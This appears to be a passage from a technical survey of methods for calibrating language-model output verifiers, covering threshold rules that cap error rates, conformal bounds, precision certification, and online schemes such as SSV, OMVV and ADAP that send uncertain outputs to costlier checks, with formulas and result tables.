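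Their own rule leaves a margin for chance. To cap the FPR at r, it sorts the scores of n held-out wrong outputs from lowest to highest, takes the k-th score as the threshold and accepts only outputs that score higher. Let t be the score that a share r of all wrong outputs exceed. The threshold is too lenient only if it is below t, which means that at least k of the n scores are below t. Each score is below t with probability 1 − r, so the chance of exceeding the cap is at most

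sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − r)ʲ × rⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The rule uses the smallest k that brings this sum down to δ.

To cap the FPR at 5% with 95% confidence, a developer with a sample of 59 wrong outputs sets the threshold at the highest score among them. With 100 wrong outputs, one may score above the threshold, and with 1,000, 38 may, so the error rate allowed in the sample gets closer to 5% as the sample grows. To cap the FNR instead, the developer sorts the scores of correct outputs and counts up from the lowest.

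Nie and colleagues used this rule, at 90% confidence, when they tested OSVerify on 100 held-out valid proofs. Under this rule, whole-solution voting could meet the 5% cap only by accepting everything, because at least two of the valid proofs had received all 16 possible votes for rejection. Any threshold that rejected anything would have rejected those proofs too. With a 10% cap, voting rejected 17 of the 58 invalid test solutions, while their method rejected 47.

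If an answer checker has marked some correct outputs as wrong, their high scores push the threshold up, and the verifier rejects more correct outputs than it needs to. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the threshold rule to account for these labelling errors. The adjusted rule sets a lower threshold and still keeps the true error rate under the cap with high probability.

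Conformal methods also use ordered scores, but their basic guarantee is weaker. For a new output, they calculate

(1 + number of held-out wrong outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and accept the output if the result is at most r. This keeps the FPR at or below r on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. For a 5% cap, 19 wrong outputs are enough, compared with 59 for the previous rule. But with only 19, there is a 38% chance that the particular threshold chosen has an FPR above 5%.

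### Capping the share of accepted outputs that are wrong

Users often care more about precision than about either error rate, and a labelled sample can support a claim about precision too. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested how well this works with few labels. The study set thresholds for seven open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters answering GSM8K questions, using 67 to 158 labelled problems per model.

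The standard procedure tries up to 20 thresholds and divides the acceptable risk among them. To certify with 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted outputs are wrong, it needs at least 51 accepted outputs with no errors. When the target was three quarters of the generator's error rate, the procedure usually could not certify any threshold, and it accepted only 5% of outputs on average.

Balaji's alternative is to fix the candidate thresholds and their order before looking at the labelled sample. Testing starts with a threshold that should accept enough outputs to pass, then moves to looser ones until a test fails. Because testing stops at the first failure, every test can use the full 10% risk. This raised the average share of outputs accepted to 16%.

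A procedure that rarely issues certificates can meet its guarantee even if most of the certificates it issues are false. The guarantee limits the chance of issuing a false certificate to 10%, but every run without a certificate counts as a success. If the procedure issues a certificate in only 5% of runs, all of those certificates could be false. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those certificates were false. The true error rate was usually only slightly above the target, but a developer should still check how often the procedure issues a certificate.

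### What a calibrated cap leaves open

Even when the average error rate is below a cap, the rate on an individual problem can exceed it. A verifier with a low average FNR can still reject every correct output on some problems. The average can also be low despite a high FNR on hard problems, like the one Zhou and colleagues measured, because most correct outputs come from easy problems. The labelled outputs should also come from many problems, since 59 answers to one question provide little evidence about the error rate on the next.

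The cap also assumes that new outputs resemble the labelled ones. Balaji took thresholds set on GSM8K and applied them to the same models' answers on other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In the median case, accepted answers were wrong 94% as often as the model's answers overall, so the verifier barely filtered them. Using a new generator or training the generator against the verifier can also break the assumption.

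Selecting from many outputs can also push the error rate above the target, because each extra wrong output is another chance of a false acceptance. In Balaji's experiments, thresholds set on single answers were less reliable when applied to the highest-scoring of 32 answers. For one verifier, which used Qwen3-4B's internal activations, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. The rate also rose for two other verifiers, but not for the best one.

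Developers should calibrate the threshold on outputs selected in the same way as in use. If a system will draw 100 outputs per problem, the developer can draw 100 on each of 59 problems that the generator cannot solve and record the highest-scoring wrong output for each problem. If the verifier accepts none of these 59 outputs, the chance of a false acceptance on a similar problem is below 5%, at 95% confidence, even if errors on the same problem are related. However, this can make a system accept very few answers. With this calibration and 32 answers per problem, Balaji's procedure accepted at most 0.5% of selected answers in three of the four main cases.

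### Sending uncertain outputs to a reliable check

A verifier can accept the outputs it scores highly, reject those with low scores and send the rest to a slower, more reliable check, such as a human expert or a long test suite. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this with a language-model judge. When the judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web and asks it again. If the judge is still too uncertain, a person reviews the answer. The method uses a human-labelled sample to set the uncertainty limit so that the error rate among the judge's own verdicts stays below a target with high confidence.

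Kiyani and colleagues worked out when a check is worthwhile. Suppose a cheap verifier's score w equals the true probability that an output is correct. Let a false acceptance cost as much as c_FP checks and a false rejection as much as c_FN checks. As in Elkan's rule, accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − w) × c_FP and rejecting costs w × c_FN, while checking costs 1. The cheapest policy has two thresholds:

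- accept without a check if w is above 1 − 1/c_FP;
- reject without a check if w is below 1/c_FN;
- check everything in between.

If either mistake is ten times as bad as having to do a check, the system should check outputs that score between 0.1 and 0.9. If both are less than twice as bad, no output is worth checking. The number of checks avoided depends on how often the verifier gives scores near 0 or 1. A verifier that scored every output at the base rate would have accurate probabilities, but its scores wouldn't help decide which outputs to check.

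### Selective Strong Verification

Real scores are rarely accurate probabilities, and the mix of problems can change over time. In February 2026, Kiyani and colleagues introduced Selective Strong Verification (SSV), which adjusts the two thresholds as outputs arrive. It treats the reliable check's result as correct and aims for an FPR of α and an FNR of β, counting only mistakes that the check did not catch.

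SSV always checks outputs that score between the thresholds. It also checks a random share of the others and follows the result. Without these random checks, a threshold that was too lenient could let wrong outputs through indefinitely, because no check would reveal the errors.

The system adjusts the thresholds only after it checks an output. Let A be the accept threshold, R the reject threshold, η the step size, and q the probability that the system would check an output with the same score as the one it checked. If that score is between the thresholds, q is 1.

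- If the output is wrong and scored above A, A rises by η × (1 − α)/q. If it is wrong and scored lower, A falls by η × α/q.
- If the output is correct and scored below R, R falls by η × (1 − β)/q. If it is correct and scored higher, R rises by η × β/q.

The thresholds may meet but not cross. Dividing by q compensates for unchecked outputs, so if the system audits one output in five, each audit counts five times. If a share F of wrong outputs scores above A, the average change in A per wrong output is η × (F − α). A therefore rises when the FPR is too high and falls when the system is stricter than necessary.

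The table follows seven outputs with both targets at 10%, a step size of 0.02 and audits of one output in five. The thresholds start at 0.2 and 0.8.

| Output | Score | What happens | R afterwards | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Accepted without a check, although it is wrong | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.55 | Checked, wrong, rejected | 0.200 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.86 | Audited, wrong, rejected | 0.200 | 0.888 |
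| 4 | 0.84 | Checked, correct, accepted | 0.202 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.10 | Rejected without a check | 0.202 | 0.888 |
| 6 | 0.15 | Audited, correct, accepted | 0.112 | 0.888 |
| 7 | 0.18 | Checked, wrong, rejected | 0.112 | 0.886 |

Output 1 is a false positive that the system does not detect. The audit of output 3 finds another false positive and raises A by 0.09, so the system checks output 4 instead of accepting it immediately. The audit of output 6 lowers R in the same way, so the system checks output 7.

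#### What SSV guarantees

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the FPR over the whole stream is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ)/(Nq)) + log(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where N is the number of wrong outputs so far and q is now the lowest audit probability. The same bound holds for the FNR, with β and the number of correct outputs. The proof makes no assumption about the generator, the cheap verifier or the order of the problems. Problems can get harder over time, or depend on earlier decisions, and the only randomness it relies on is the choice of audits.

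This generality makes the guarantee loose for short streams. The table gives the amount added to the target, in percentage points, for a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

| Wrong outputs so far | 1% audited | 10% audited | 50% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 100 | 35 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

With a 10% audit rate, reducing the extra term to 0.1 percentage points would take about 88 million wrong outputs. For a fixed threshold, about 3,000 wrong outputs can support a claim that the FPR is below 0.1%, if new outputs resemble the sample.

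SSV's cap is still an average over the stream and applies to single outputs, so precision can be low when few outputs are correct.

#### Results

In the experiments, the error rates stayed much closer to their targets than the bound requires. GPT-4o-mini answered problems from MATH, DeepSeek-Chat scored the answers, and GPT-4o served as the reliable check by comparing them with reference answers. With both targets at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%. The step sizes and starting thresholds differed across difficulty levels and targets, and a developer would have to choose them without knowing the results.

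The number of checks fell most where the verifier's scores were most decisive. On the hardest MATH problems, SSV solved 60% with two checks per problem, while checking every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem. The second test used small Sudoku puzzles, where the verifier scored one move at a time and a program served as the reliable check.

| Method on Sudoku | Puzzles solved | Checks per puzzle |
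|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, both targets 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, SSV used 46% fewer checks than checking every move and solved almost as many puzzles.

### Choosing among several verifiers

SSV uses the same cheap verifier throughout, even if another would suit the current problems better. In October 2026, *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* extended the method to a pool of verifiers. Its algorithm, Online Multi-Verifier Verification (OMVV), gives each verifier a weight and, for each output, picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

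The chosen verifier scores the output. OMVV combines this score with the share of the generator's other answers to the same question that agree with the output. Each verifier has its own pair of thresholds, which follow SSV's update rule. The weights then change according to a loss for each verifier,

λ × (score − truth)² + (1 − λ) × cost of running the verifier,

where truth is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much accuracy counts. The first part is known only when the system has used that verifier and checked the output, so OMVV divides it by the probability of both happening. If it picks a verifier half the time and audits one output in ten, an audited mistake counts 20 times.

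OMVV guarantees that the pooled FPR and FNR stay within their targets plus an extra term, as in SSV, but the term shrinks more slowly because each verifier learns only from its own share of the outputs. With two verifiers used equally often, the main part of the term is at least 1.4 times as large. OMVV also limits regret, which is how much more loss it incurs than the best single verifier would have. Expected regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of outputs, so the average excess per output tends to zero. However, the loss doesn't count the reliable checks, so it doesn't directly penalize a verifier that often requires them.

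The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with a running cost of 0.1 and a 3-billion-parameter verifier with a running cost of 0.2, relative to a cost of 1 for a reliable check. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem. The table compares OMVV with SSV on each verifier alone, with both error targets at 20%.

| Dataset | Problems solved, better single verifier | Problems solved, OMVV | FPR, single verifiers | FPR, OMVV | Cost per output, cheaper single verifier | Cost per output, OMVV |
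|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.8% | 73.3% | 58% and 77% | 16% | 0.343 | 0.308 |
| Zebra Logic | 75.0% | 85.5% | 56% and 84% | 18% | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| TriviaQA | 80.5% | 83.3% | 33% and 40% | 20% | 0.293 | 0.278 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 93.8% | 96.7% | 26% and 48% | 14% | 0.272 | 0.263 |

SSV missed its FPR target on every dataset. These misses are consistent with its guarantee, which is very loose for streams of at most 3,000 outputs and so offers little protection early on. OMVV met both targets throughout, even when easy and hard MATH problems alternated one by one.

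Part of OMVV's advantage may come from the agreement between answers rather than from the choice of verifier. The small verifiers gave even wrong MATH answers an average score of about 0.83, so their scores alone were little help. The experiments do not test the two improvements separately.

The cost saving on MATH is also uncertain. OMVV reportedly chose the cheaper verifier 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. At those rates, running the verifiers would cost at least 0.145 per output, but the reported total leaves only 0.113 for them after subtracting the cost of the checks. Using the higher figure would remove nearly all of the saving.

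#### What exploration costs

If 80% of outputs have decisive scores and the system audits 10% of those, audits add checks on 8% of all outputs. Auditing only 1% would reduce this to 0.8%, but it would make the main part of the extra term in the error guarantee about three times as large and the regret bound up to three times as large. Rare audits therefore save money at first but leave mistakes undiscovered for longer.

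When an audit finds that an output is wrong, SSV blocks the output, but OMVV only updates its thresholds and weights and still accepts the output. Acting on the audit's result in OMVV would prevent these errors without any more checks.

### When low error rates require checking nearly everything

A system can keep both error rates low with few checks only if the initial verifier separates correct outputs from wrong ones well. If the verifier's score is uninformative, the system can accept a random share α of outputs and reject a random share β, but it has to check the rest. With both caps at 5%, it has to check 90% of outputs.

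For better verifiers, if the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the share of outputs that need a check depends on the AUC and the caps, not on the base rate.

| AUC of the cheap verifier | Checked, both caps 10% | Checked, both caps 5% | Checked, both caps 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.74 | 54% | 72% | 91% |
| 0.88 | 25% | 44% | 74% |
| 0.98 | 0% | 5% | 27% |

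In the SSV experiments, the weak verifier's AUC was 0.88 on easy MATH problems and 0.74 on the hardest. Keeping both error rates at 1% on the hardest problems would require checking an estimated 90% or so of outputs.

Confident mistakes can raise the required share further. If 2% of wrong outputs score as high as the best correct ones, no threshold lets the system accept outputs unchecked and stay within an FPR cap of 1%. The system can still save work by rejecting low-scoring outputs.

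In that situation, the easily computed score is still useful for deciding what to check first. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) study systems that return an output only after it passes the reliable check, so the easily computed score cannot cause a false positive. They prove that the policy using the fewest resources checks an output only if its chance of passing is above a threshold, and otherwise generates another.

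Suppose generating and scoring an output takes 1 unit of work, and checking it takes 10. The top-scoring 10% of outputs pass half the time, and the rest pass 2% of the time. Finding one output that passes takes 162 units on average if every output is checked, and 40 if only the top group is checked.

The best threshold depends on the problem and is usually unknown, so Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, draws larger and larger batches of outputs and checks the highest-scoring ones in each. As long as higher-scoring outputs are at least as likely to pass as lower-scoring ones, ADAP's expected cost is within a constant factor of the best possible. In tests, its cost was lower than that of the cheapest fixed plan that solved the same problems, by a factor of 2.9 on competition mathematics and 5.5 on programming.

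Both the theory and the tests cover only problems that the generator can sometimes solve. On any other problem, the search would continue until the budget ran out. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that some assumption linking scores to correctness is necessary. Without one, the correct outputs could have any score, so any method that doesn't know the relationship can be forced to use far more resources than the best policy.
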